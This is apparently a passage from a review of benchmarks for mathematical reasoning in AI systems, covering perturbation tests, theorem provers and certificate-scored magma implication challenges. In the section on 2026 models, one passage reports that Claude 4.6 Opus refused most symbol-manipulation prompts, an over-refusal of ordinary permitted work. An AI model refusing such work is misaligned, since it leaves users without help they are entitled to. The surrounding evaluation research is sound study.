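SymPy wins by about 31 points on the first set and loses by about 28 on the last. The last set consists of backward problems, much like the ones on which the network beat Mathematica. The functions in the first set often have larger coefficients than those in the network's training data, which fits what Welleck and colleagues found. A researcher who used only one of these sets would report a clear winner, but which system won would depend on the set.

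The original result also holds up on Lample and Charton's three test sets, where the network solved between 97.5% and 99.5% of the items Moreno Arcas drew. But it solved only 56.5% of 92 problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, and 28.0% of 200 from the test suite of Rubi, a rule-based integration program. These results show that the network's near-perfect score was specific to the generators that produced its training data. All the samples contain only problems that the new network could represent, which excludes formulas with several variables, for example. SymPy's scores on the contest and Rubi problems are not reported, so the results do not show which system is better on those problems.

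The 2019 network could recover a short formula from its long, complicated derivative better than the software it competed with, which is a real mathematical skill. But it was tested against that software on problems from one generator. Calling this skill at integration assumes that the network would do about as well on integrals from other sources, and so far the evidence is against that.

### From writing integrals to choosing methods

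Later researchers mostly use specialised networks to guide exact software rather than to produce the integral itself. One system that Shafiq and colleagues describe suggests the next rule to SymPy's step-by-step integrator, which then needs about a sixth as many steps. AlphaIntegrator works similarly and solved 87.3% of its test problems, compared with 83.3% for the SymPy module that produced its training examples.

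Maple has 13 integration methods and tries them one after another until one works. The methods can return very different formulas for the same integral, all of them correct. Barket, England and Gerhard (2025), in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, trained networks to predict which methods would succeed and which would give the shortest answer. Given r²cos²(x) + r²sin²(x), Maple normally integrates the two terms separately and returns

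r²(cos(x)·sin(x)/2 + x/2) + r²(−cos(x)·sin(x)/2 + x/2).

The method the network selected returns r²x. Davis had expected rule-based software to simplify trick questions like this easily, but Maple simplified this one only when the network selected the method.

This arrangement addresses Davis's objection about wrong answers, because Maple still does the mathematics. Researchers have also addressed some of the complaints about data. In 2023 Barket and colleagues introduced a generator that writes a formula with unknown coefficients and uses the Risch algorithm to find the values that make it integrable. For example, (a/x + b/x²)eˣ is integrable when b = −a, and its integral is then a·eˣ/x. The generator can produce problems and answers of similar length, which the forward and backward methods rarely do. By 2025 the group had extended its generators to special functions.

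Unlike the comparison with Mathematica, the 2025 work also tested its networks on problems that did not come from its own generators. On 70,000 held-out problems from six generators, the best network picked the method with the shortest answer almost 90% of the time. Barket and colleagues then tested it on 13,040 problems from the suite Maple's developers use to test their software, which grew partly out of users' bug reports and requests. The network's score fell to 73%, but it still clearly beat Maple's usual procedure. An earlier design, which learned to pick the best method but not to rank the rest, had also done well on the held-out problems, but its lead over Maple's procedure almost disappeared on Maple's suite.

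Shafiq and colleagues report that the field still has no agreed benchmark for integration, although the Rubi and Maple collections provide independent tests. Letters that stand for constants, such as the a in Davis's 1/(x² + a²), also remain a weak point. The 2025 training data contained none, and among the problems in Maple's suite on which the best network chose badly, 57% contained them.

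## Do high scores survive small changes to the problems?

The 2019 integration network could integrate 30 cos(39x) but not 17 cos(83x), although a student who can do the first can also do the second. Researchers look for such failures systematically with perturbation tests. They change each original problem, or seed, in a way that should not matter to someone who understands it, and see whether a model's accuracy falls. The substitutivity test for tree networks worked the same way, replacing part of an equation with something equal to it.

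Suppose a model can solve a share u of the original problems by reasoning and has only memorised a further share m. It scores u + m on the originals and u on the changed versions, so the drop equals m, provided the changed versions are no harder. If each changed version adds k steps, and the model gets each added step right with probability r, its score on them is u·rᵏ. For example, if a model has memorised nothing, solves 90% of the originals and gets 97% of added steps right, adding five steps would still lower its score from 90% to 77%. A drop is therefore good evidence of memorisation only if researchers can rule out the added steps as the cause.

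### One integral changed three ways

Shalyt and colleagues change the problems in ASyMOB, their benchmark of symbolic math, in three ways. The integral of x²eˣ, which a student can find by integrating by parts twice, shows how these changes differ.

| Change | Problem | Answer (without the constant) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the seed) | ∫ x²eˣ dx | eˣ(x² − 2x + 2) |
| Symbolic: add a letter that stands for a constant | ∫ x²e^(Fx) dx | e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³ |
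| Numeric: put a number in place of the letter | ∫ x²e^(17x) dx | e^(17x)(289x² − 34x + 2)/4913 |
| Meaning-preserving: multiply by an expression equal to 1 | ∫ (sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx))·x²eˣ dx | eˣ(x² − 2x + 2) |

All four problems call for integration by parts, but each change adds a step. The letter F requires a substitution, the number 17 requires arithmetic such as 17³ = 4913, and the sum of squares requires a simplification. A model may fail at any of these steps and still be able to integrate by parts.

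Other changes turn the problem into a different one. For example, replacing x² with x^(2B) leads to an answer that contains a special function, the incomplete gamma function. Shalyt and colleagues exclude such changes because they require new skills.

### Early tests on derivations and word problems

In *A Symbolic Framework for Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning and Generalisation with Transformers*, Meadows, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested models on derivations that a program generated with SymPy. Each derivation starts from an equation such as Q(x) = log x and applies a series of operations, each named in an annotation. In half of the derivations, the last equation does not match its annotation, and the model has to tell which derivations are sound. The table shows accuracy on three-step derivations for GPT-4 and for five small language models from the older BERT family. The researchers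 had trained the BERT models on this task.

| Change | BERT models (average) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| Greek letters replace the variables | 72.9% | 77.5% |
| The two sides of each equation swap places | 65.7% | 78.5% |
| A new annotation reverses the right answer | 59.2% | 50.0% |

The first two changes should make no difference, and for GPT-4 they made almost none. The last change reverses the correct verdict on the same final equation, so a model that ignored the annotations would keep its old verdicts and score about 22%. GPT-4 evidently used them to some extent, but did no better than guessing. A test with only harmless changes would have missed this weakness.

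A year later, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made perturbation tests widely known. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the school word problems in GSM8K into templates, filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, and tested 25 models. They also added clauses that made the problems longer, and remarks that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
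|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, which is irrelevant to the total of 190, but o1-mini subtracted them and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

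Another explanation is that school problems seldom include a fact that isn't needed, so a model may be guessing that the question's writer wanted it used. If so, seeing solved examples in which the remark plays no part should help. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave such examples to two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, and neither improved. This counts against the explanation for those two models, though larger ones might respond better.

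The drops in score from changing names and numbers are much less certain. A score on 100 questions can easily be three or four points off by chance, but the original analysis treated it as exact. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected to this, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Chance cannot explain the effect of adding irrelevant remarks, which lowered the scores of the models in the table by between 19 and 67 points.

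Arithmetic slips may also explain some of the smaller drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K, 98.3% with new names and numbers, and 97.1% with two extra clauses. They consider arithmetic an unlikely cause, but small differences build up over a solution. If a problem takes four calculations, new names and numbers lower the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for about two of the model's eight lost points. Arithmetic would not account for much of the fall to 41.8% with two extra clauses, since a model that gets 97.1% of calculations right would get six in a row right about 84% of the time. But the extra clauses also make the problems harder to work out, so that fall is weak evidence of memorisation.

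### One hundred seeds, 35,368 problems

Shalyt and colleagues presented the full version of ASyMOB at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It tests university mathematics and contains no word problems, so a model cannot fail by misreading one. Of its 100 seeds, 55 come from existing benchmarks and olympiads, and the researchers wrote the other 45. The 100 seeds cover integrals (30), differential equations (23), series (22), limits (15) and hypergeometric functions (10).

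The researchers added between two and five letters to each seed by hand. A program then produced the other versions by removing letters in every combination, replacing them with random numbers of up to ten digits, or replacing them with expressions equal to 1. Five of these expressions are easy and the other five are hard. The meaning-preserving versions make up 19,330 of the 35,368 problems, so they largely determine a model's overall score.

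Each model had one attempt at each problem. The scores below are percentages, and only those in the last column were obtained with code. The overall scores include a further 10,000 numeric versions that measure consistency, but the numeric column does not.

| System | Seeds | Symbolic | Numeric | Meaning-preserving | All | All, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 69.5 |
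| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 | – |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 39.2 | 45.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 3.8 | 11.8 | – |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 | – |

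The three leaders keep about 82% of their seed score across the whole benchmark, compared with 63% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 27% for GPT-4o-mini. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have become more robust than their seed scores alone would predict. Three models are a small sample for this claim, but the difference is large. All three write out long workings before they answer, which probably helps with problems that need simplifying first.

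SymPy's row may be the most informative. Its score drops by 61 points, more than that of any model without code, although SymPy follows programmed rules and has no training problems to remember. It drops so far partly because Shalyt and colleagues chose seeds that computer algebra could solve. SymPy also fails to recognise two of the five hard expressions as equal to 1. WolframAlpha gave a wrong answer to one limit after the researchers added three letters. A large drop can therefore come from rules that are too limited, without any memorisation.

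Shalyt and colleagues made several checks on other possible causes:

- **Length.** Replacing every added letter with 1 lengthens some problems by only 3% to 4%, yet in some cases success fell by half or more. One-digit numbers and letters add the same number of characters, and the letters did more harm.
- **Unfamiliar expressions.** The tested models could simplify each of the ten expressions when it appeared alone. They might still make a mistake when a problem contains several of them.
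- **Memory of the seeds.** The researchers put the seed and its answer in the prompt for three models. On versions with 1 in place of every letter, scores rose by 2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 27% for GPT-4o and 43.5% for Nemotron Super. On versions with three letters or three-digit numbers, the gains were 2%, 5.1% and 6.8%.

The last check makes the scores on harder versions more trustworthy, since seeing the seed barely improved them. It does not show how much memorization had already contributed to the seed scores. Because problems from the same seed resemble one another, the researchers estimate that the set is equivalent to about 1,440 independent questions, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The top three models are therefore statistically tied, but their lead over the rest exceeds the margin of error.

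Using code more than doubled GPT-4o's overall score, from 16.8% to 35.3%, and raised its seed score from 40% to 76%. Its results were then similar to SymPy's. GPT-4o scored 57.1% on symbolic changes and 15.1% on meaning-preserving ones, while SymPy scored 56.7% and 21.9%. GPT-4o was probably passing most problems to SymPy, in which case its lower scores on the changed problems partly reflect SymPy's limits. GPT-4o and the computer algebra systems each failed alone on one integral, but GPT-4o solved it when the researchers told it to simplify the problem before using Mathematica. Using code did not help the strongest models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nine points with it.

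Shalyt and colleagues argue that the overall decline supports Mirzadeh and colleagues' view that current models cannot reason logically. SymPy's decline and the leading models' scores of about 80% on meaning-preserving changes both undermine that inference. The results are better evidence that weaker models have trouble organising several steps, even when they can do each step separately.

### Theorem provers and combined inequalities

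*Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests theorem provers, which here are language models that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its 75 seed problems are olympiad-style inequalities that follow from standard results. One such result, AM-GM, is that the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean, so x + y ≥ 2√(xy).

Zhao and colleagues made two kinds of variant from each seed. For one, they copied the seed with new variables and combined the copy with the original, usually by multiplying them, as in (x + y)(z + w) ≥ 4√(xyzw). For the other, they transformed the variables, for example by squaring them, which gives x² + y² ≥ 2xy. Someone who can prove the seed should find both variants easy. The table shows the share of the 25 AM-GM problems that each prover solved within 32 attempts.

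| Prover | Seed | Two copies combined | Variables transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0% | 58.6% | 52.5% |
| Kimina-Prover (7B) | 59.4% | 11.7% | 45.2% |
| STP | 59.1% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6% | 0.4% | 14.0% |

Over all 75 seeds, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B fell from about 66% to 47% on combined copies and 42% on transformed variables, the drops of roughly 20 points that the paper highlights. Its loss on combined copies was the smallest of any prover, but Kimina-Prover lost less on transformed variables, about 14 points. More attempts narrowed some gaps. With 3,200 attempts, DeepSeek's prover solved 96% of the AM-GM seeds and 84% of the combined copies, but Goedel's prover still solved only 4% of the copies. Zhao and colleagues also found a gap for DeepSeek's much larger 671B version, so size alone does not remove the problem.

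The provers' methods suggest a cause for the drop. Most of them seldom applied AM-GM in their Lean code, even when their comments named it. Instead, they used a built-in search procedure that tries to derive the inequality from the fact that squares cannot be negative. A prover that handles the seed this way has no AM-GM argument to reuse, and doubling the number of variables gives the procedure much more to search. The drop therefore reflects a real weakness, although memorisation need not be involved. The seed scores overstated how well the provers could use standard inequalities.

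As one control, the researchers gave o3, a general-purpose model, some combined problems in ordinary mathematical language, and it reliably broke them into parts and solved them. This suggests that the difficulty is writing formal proofs, not the mathematics, though o3 is also a different model from the provers.

As another control, the researchers supplied the complete proof of the seed. They report that performance remained poor and conclude that the models cannot combine what they know. However, with 128 attempts, the proof raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 32.6% to 84.0% on combined copies of problems that use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, another standard result. The model improved in five of the six groups of changed problems; the exception was the combined AM-GM copies, where it scored 19.2% without the proof and 16.0% with it. For this model at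 least, part of the weakness was in finding or writing the seed's proof.

### When training produces the stability

A high score on changed problems can also mislead, because a model may have trained on similar changes. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training Goedel's prover on about 8,000 proofs of problems derived from the AM-GM seeds. With 3,200 attempts, its score on combined AM-GM copies rose from 4% to 56%. It hardly improved on other seeds or on transformed variables, so the higher score doesn't show that it learned to combine inequalities in general.

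Mirzadeh and colleagues had a similar result with Phi-3.5. Training it on 10,000 word problems with one extra clause slightly raised its score on such problems but lowered its score on problems with two extra clauses. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that keeps rewriting a problem, without changing its meaning, until a model fails. In this case, training on the rewritten problems made models significantly more robust, so a later test with the same kinds of rewriting would be weaker evidence of understanding.

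Shalyt and colleagues welcome such training because, they argue, a model that improves on freshly generated problems has learned some mathematics. Their argument is reasonable as long as the improvement extends to changes that the training did not include.

Sun, Hu and colleagues wrote 40 problem generators for *OMEGA*, a NeurIPS 2025 benchmark that tests how far models can extend what they learn in training. They matched each training set with tests of three kinds of generalisation. The exploratory tests require using a known method on a more complex case, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on an octagon. The compositional tests require combining methods learned separately, such as finding a greatest common divisor and finding the roots of a polynomial.

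Transformative generalisation requires a new approach. In one example, the training problems involve counting the words that can be formed from a few letters, which can be done by listing cases. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be formed from three letters, each available n − 1 times. Listing cases is impractical for large n. Without the limit there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that use the same letter n times exceed the limit, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

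After further training, Qwen models improved notably on exploratory problems, only a little on compositional ones and hardly at all on transformative ones. The test problems were designed to be harder than the training problems, so failing them does not imply that a model had memorised the easier ones. The experiment is valuable because the researchers knew what the additional training contained, which outsiders cannot know about a commercial model.

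Sun and colleagues also tested leading models without further training and found that accuracy fell almost to zero on the most complex problems. Some models found the right solution early, then abandoned it while checking. Others avoided long, tedious calculations that they could have done correctly, so low scores at that level partly measure persistence.

Meadows et al. and Sun et al. generated their own training examples, so they knew which test problems were unfamiliar to their models. For the language models they tested, GSM-Symbolic and ASyMOB could only change the numbers and formulas so that memorised answers would be useless.

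### How the models of 2026 compare

Most of the large drops come from older or smaller models. GSM-Symbolic tested models from 2024 and earlier, many with fewer than ten billion parameters, and ASyMOB tested models from 2024 to mid-2025. Even in 2024, GPT-4o's score barely fell when names and numbers changed, so that part of GSM-Symbolic can no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied several kinds of change, at different strengths, to the same 100 seed questions. GPT-4o-mini collapsed when given distracting or lengthy context, and it was the only tested model to collapse under distraction. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini were also largely robust to new formats and wording. Those two models are from 2025, so their results make it unlikely that irrelevant remarks would lower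 the scores of the strongest 2026 models as much as they lowered o1-preview's.

Direct evidence on newer models comes from harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes 13 changes to the text and layout of problems from the AIME, an American contest for high-school students. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, compared with 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But Gemini's score fell to 65% when the text ran vertically in a snaking path.

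Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, about as much as the small models, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so only the individual responses could show whether the model had refused or made a mathematical error.

Gaps and additions in a worked solution have little effect on strong models' scores. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) asked models to finish solutions with steps missing or unnecessary steps added. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% or more with and without these changes.

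Typing errors still lower scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on GSM8K questions with corrupted text. Under the more damaging of two kinds of corruption, accuracy fell from 97% to 82% in standard mode and from 96% to 73% with extended thinking. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the disruption. But typing errors, unlike a new variable name, can remove information that a reader needs, so the result is better evidence about how the model reads damaged text than about its mathematics.

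*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests even newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on scientific tasks spread over several exchanges. Across eight models and 13 kinds of change, average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.2%. The tasks are not purely mathematical, so the results are not equivalent to ASyMOB scores, but the 5.5-point drop is far smaller than the 28-point gap between ASyMOB's average seed and overall scores.

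## What changes when a proof or counterexample is required

Changing a problem can expose a memorised answer, but most perturbation tests still score only the final answer. A stricter test also requires a certificate, meaning a proof or counterexample that a program can check. One test closely related to equation verification recently switched from scoring answers alone to scoring certificates, so its results can be compared under both rules.

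### One law implying another

The task concerns magmas. A magma is a set with one operation, ◇, that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation need not be commutative or associative, or follow any other rule. A law is an equation, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, that must hold for every choice of elements. One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second.

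For example, x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because the first law holds for every y, including x itself. Commutativity does not imply associativity. One counterexample is the NAND operation on the elements 0 and 1, where a ◇ b is 0 if a and b are both 1, and 1 otherwise. Swapping a and b doesn't change the result, so the operation is commutative. But it isn't associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1.

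Random evaluation cannot settle such questions in general, because there is no fixed operation to evaluate. A program can test some magmas, but a proof has to cover all of them. The usual way to find a proof is to derive new laws from the first until the second follows. Kissas (2026), in *Rózsa*, gives the example of a magma that obeys

x ◇ ((y ◇ z) ◇ w) = x.

If z has the form (p ◇ q) ◇ r, the law reduces y ◇ z to y, which leaves x ◇ (y ◇ w) = x. If w has the form p ◇ q, this simpler law reduces y ◇ w to y, which leaves x ◇ y = x. Every product therefore equals its leftmost element, so ((a ◇ b) ◇ c) ◇ d = a.

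### Twenty-two million implications

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to settle such questions in bulk. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) describe the result in *The Equational Theories Project*. Volunteers set out to determine whether each of the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times implies each of the others, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. By April 2025 they had answered all of them, and Lean had checked every answer.

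About 37% of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof, since the rest follow by chaining implications or by reversing the order of the operation's inputs throughout. Disproving the false ones took more inventiveness. Participants worked on the hardest one for several months, and the Lean proof that it is false is just over 4,000 lines long.

Most of the true implications are true for the same simple reason. Consider the law

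x = (y ◇ (z ◇ w)) ◇ (u ◇ v).

The right side does not contain x, so if the other variables stay fixed, every element equals the same value. The magma can therefore have only one element, and a one-element magma obeys every law. Bolan and colleagues found 1,496 laws that force a magma to have only one element, and each of them implies all 4,694 laws. Together they account for about 7.0 million of the 8.2 million true implications, or 86%. A system can therefore answer correctly for most true implications without looking at the second law.

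### Counterexamples that have to be infinite

Garrett Birkhoff proved that every true implication has a finite derivation. A program that tries all derivations, shortest first, will eventually find one. To refute a false implication, a program can try every operation on two elements, then on three, and so on.

Cázares (2026), in *Less Is More*, states that this second search settles every false case, and that the true cases are the ones without a general method. That is wrong on both counts. If every false implication had a finite counterexample, running the two searches side by side would decide every question of this kind, but the general problem is undecidable. Even among the project's 4,694 laws, 820 or 822 false implications hold in every finite magma, so only an infinite one can refute them. (The count is uncertain because nobody knows whether two of the implications have a finite counterexample.)

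One such pair is

x ◇ y = (z ◇ (x ◇ y)) ◇ z and x ◇ y = z ◇ ((x ◇ y) ◇ z).

Under the first law, multiplying any product w by z on the left and then on the right gives w back. Left multiplication by z therefore never sends two different products to the same result. If there are finitely many products, it must then produce all of them, so multiplying w by z on the right and then on the left also gives w back, which is the second law.

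In an infinite magma, left multiplication can miss some products. Take the integers and add one extra element, q. Let a ◇ b = −a − b for integers a and b. For each integer n, let q ◇ n = 2n, and let n ◇ q be n/2 if n is even and 0 if n is odd. Let q ◇ q = 0. The first law holds when z is an integer, because −(−z − w) − z = w, and when z is q, because doubling a number and then halving it returns the original number. The second law fails when z is q and w is 1, because 1 ◇ q = 0 and q ◇ 0 = 0, not 1.

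### Scoring only "true" or "false"

In March 2026 Tao and Damek Davis, a mathematician who was not involved in Ernest Davis's critiques, turned the project's results into a competition hosted by the SAIR Foundation. *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), Tao's post on the blog What's new, describes the first stage. Each entrant wrote a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes. A language model was given the sheet and two laws, and had to say whether the first law implied the second. Small, cheap models were right about half the time without a sheet, and a good one raised this to between 55% and 60%.

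Cázares tested more than 40 sheets, mainly with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The main results come from hard3, a public set of 400 hard problems, of which 195 are true.

| Help given | Accuracy | True implications judged correctly | False implications judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.75% | 82.6% | 38.0% |
| Best sheet | 79.25% | 95.9% | 63.4% |

Without help, the model answered "true" for 82.6% of the true implications and 62.0% of the false ones. A "true" answer therefore raises the odds that an implication holds by only about a third.

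The best sheet had the model check whether the first law forces all elements to be equal before trying a list of small magmas. As Cázares describes it, the check looks for a variable that appears exactly once on one side. This test is invalid because the law x = x ◇ y passes it, since y appears only once, on the right, yet an operation that always returns its left input satisfies that law on a set of any size. Scoring only the label still gives credit whenever the rule leads to the right answer.

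On the competition's official benchmark, the best sheet scored 55.5%, slightly below the model's 56.3% with no sheet. (Cázares gives the shortfall as 4.3 points instead of 0.8, apparently by using the 59.75% from the local test in place of the 56.3%.) A simpler sheet that had scored 71.8% locally got 65.3%.

Cázares blames a different mix of problems, but the model may have faced the same problems under different settings, such as a higher limit on output length. The paper gives the official sample as 20 problems, yet no whole number of correct answers out of 20 makes 55.5%. All 13 official hard3 scores in the paper fit a sample of 400, the size of the public set. If so, a gain of nearly 20 points vanished although the model, the sheet and the problems were all the same. A plausible score also doesn't guarantee that the model received the problem properly, since an earlier local run of this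 sheet scored 56% when a mistake left the blanks for the two laws unfilled.

Other entrants' official scores varied just as much between hard3 and another public set of hard problems, hard2.

| Sheet | hard2 | hard3 |
|---|---|---|
| "98_hard200" | 99.0% | 56.3% |
| "bank_lookup_v8" | 83.0% | 70.8% |
| "distilled-r-12" | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| "hard3_overfitted" | 51.0% | 81.3% |
| Cázares's simpler sheet | 41.0% | 65.3% |
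| Cázares's best sheet | 48.0% | 55.5% |

The sheet that scored 99% on hard2 did no better on hard3 than no sheet at all. The "distilled" sheet contains no mathematics. It uses fixed rules to turn five features of the first law, such as the number of variables and the depth of the tree, into a verdict. Because it ignores the second law, it is much like the control for shortcuts described earlier, which hid one side of an equation. Some success is legitimate, because a law that forces collapse implies every other law, but 80% on a set chosen to be hard suggests that the selection of problems left patterns in the set.

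The final evaluation of this stage used new problems. In *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, Saha (2026) reports placing 85th of 1,061 participants, with an average accuracy of 57.7% across three models and three levels of difficulty. Under the rule in Saha's sheet, the model should answer "false" only if one of nine listed magmas satisfies the first law but not the second. On the hardest problems, GPT-OSS with this sheet had an accuracy of 49.7% and an F1 score of 66.4%. The F1 score combines the share of its "true" answers that were correct with the share of true implications it identified. A model that always answered "true" would get nearly the same two scores on a set split evenly between true and false implications.

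### What Lean has to accept

Stage 2 replaced the cheat sheet with a program and required a certificate in Lean for every answer. Under the rules in the SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (Stage 2), the program has up to an hour per problem in the main track and may consult a language model. The competition's software writes the statement that the certificate must prove, so an entrant cannot substitute an easier one:

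- For "true", every magma that obeys the first law obeys the second.
- For "false", some magma obeys the first law but not the second.

Lean then accepts or rejects the proof, with no partial credit. The software also rejects placeholders for missing steps and any axioms outside an approved list. To show that commutativity does not imply associativity, a program could submit the NAND table, [[1,1],[1,0]]. Lean would confirm that the operation is commutative for all four pairs of elements and that associativity fails for at least one choice of three elements. The written rules mention only finite magmas as counterexamples, but the formal statement also allows infinite ones. Without infinite counterexamples, no program could earn credit for the 820 implications that hold in every finite magma but fail in some infinite one.

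When only labels count, always answering "true" earns about half the marks on a balanced set, but it earns nothing without proofs when they are required. Certificates also protect a test from errors in its own answer key, such as the mislabelled equations in the trigonometric dataset. Lean checks the mathematics directly, so it would reject any supposed proof of a false statement, even if the answer key labelled that statement true.

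Surface patterns alone no longer earn marks, but they can still guide the search for a proof. A program might notice that the first law looks likely to force collapse and start by trying to prove that it does. If the guess is wrong, the proof fails and the program has only lost time.

### Programs that solve almost everything by search

Kissas's program, Rózsa, solved 199 of the 200 problems in the official main evaluation and tied for sixth place. It can call a language model as a last resort, and the public results do not show whether it did so in the official run. However, with the language model switched off, it solved the same 199 problems on Kissas's own computer, half of them in under three seconds.

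Rózsa alternates between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. To find a proof, it derives new laws from old ones, as in the example that ended with x ◇ y = x. This search builds on completion, a method that Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published in 1970. To find a counterexample, the program first tries all 16 operations on two elements and all 19,683 on three. Four elements allow more than four billion operations, so from there it mostly tries formulas with a few adjustable numbers, such as the remainder when 2a + 3b + 1 is divided by 11, or repairs the entries in a random table that break the first law. Of its 100 counterexamples in the main evaluation, 45 had four elements and none had more than 11.

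Ma, Zhang and Cázares (2026) had similar success a month earlier in *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*. Their program produced accepted certificates for all 1,889 problems in six public sets without calling a language model. Cázares had previously spent five weeks working on prompts for Stage 1, an easier version of the task.

Ma and colleagues caution that this is not a leaderboard result and that developers can tune a program to public problems. Their own program stores a nine-element magma that they added after its general searches had failed on twelve problems. Lean checks that magma as strictly as any other, but the check doesn't show whether the developers had already seen the problems. An earlier version scored 0 out of 800 because it was written to read the symbol ◇ and the problems used an asterisk. After a small correction it scored 800, so a score of zero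 under certificate scoring need not reflect any weakness in mathematics.

Classical search found every certificate in these runs. People did the reasoning when they designed the searches, with some help from AI assistants, which Kissas credits with support in writing the code. A certificate proves that the answer is right, whoever or whatever found it, so it doesn't answer the objection that an ordinary program can do the task.

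The searches have a clear weak spot, which Kissas measured with two further sets of problems.

| Problems | Solved without a language model |
|---|---|
| Official main set | 199 of 200 |
| True implications that the project had linked only by long chains of other results | 197 of 200 |
| False implications, nearly all of which need an infinite counterexample | 147 of 821 |

All 147 successes in the last row used either a single infinite magma that Kissas had built into the program or that magma's mirror image. They involved only six of the set's 110 first laws. A system that could invent a suitable infinite magma for each law would have an ability that Rózsa lacks.

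### Testing the construction of infinite magmas

*ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, August 2026) is a benchmark of laws that no finite magma obeys, apart from the magma with one element. Each law either forces all elements to be equal or holds in some infinite magma, and a system has to prove which. Trying finite tables does not help. Xie and colleagues want to measure "valid creativity", meaning producing something both original and provably correct. New laws can be generated after a model's training has ended, which guards against contamination.

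The generator starts from a law known to hold in an infinite magma and replaces one occurrence of a variable v with v ◇ w or w ◇ v. An automated prover then tries to rule out finite magmas with more than one element. As in the whole-number example, it uses the fact that a map from a finite set to itself reaches every element if it sends different elements to different elements. Of 10,474 candidates, 7,483 passed. The provers quickly settled 3,342 of these, and eight prover configurations with up to ten minutes each settled another 114, leaving 4,027 unsettled.

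Nobody can write out the table of an infinite magma, so the system describes one with a short list of equations. Automated provers check that the list implies the law and that it allows at least two different elements. Satisfying both is difficult. For one law, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed

y ◇ (x ◇ y) = x and x ◇ (z ◇ y) = x ◇ y.

The proposed equations do imply the law. But the first makes any element t equal to y ◇ (t ◇ y), which the second reduces to y ◇ y. All elements are therefore equal, so the proposal fails.

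Xie and colleagues tested three models on 63 easy laws that force all elements to be equal, and on 25 of the laws that the provers had left open. Each model had three attempts per law, with feedback. On the easy laws, each model only had to list the proof steps, and a program translated them into Lean.

| Model | Easy laws (of 63) | Easy laws with hints (of 63) | Open laws (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
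| o3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hints were equations that a prover had already derived from the law. They may not have helped, since a second run of o3 reproduced only one of its nine successes. On the open laws, 23 of o3's 25 final proposals had the same flaw as o4-mini's. They implied the law but allowed only one element.

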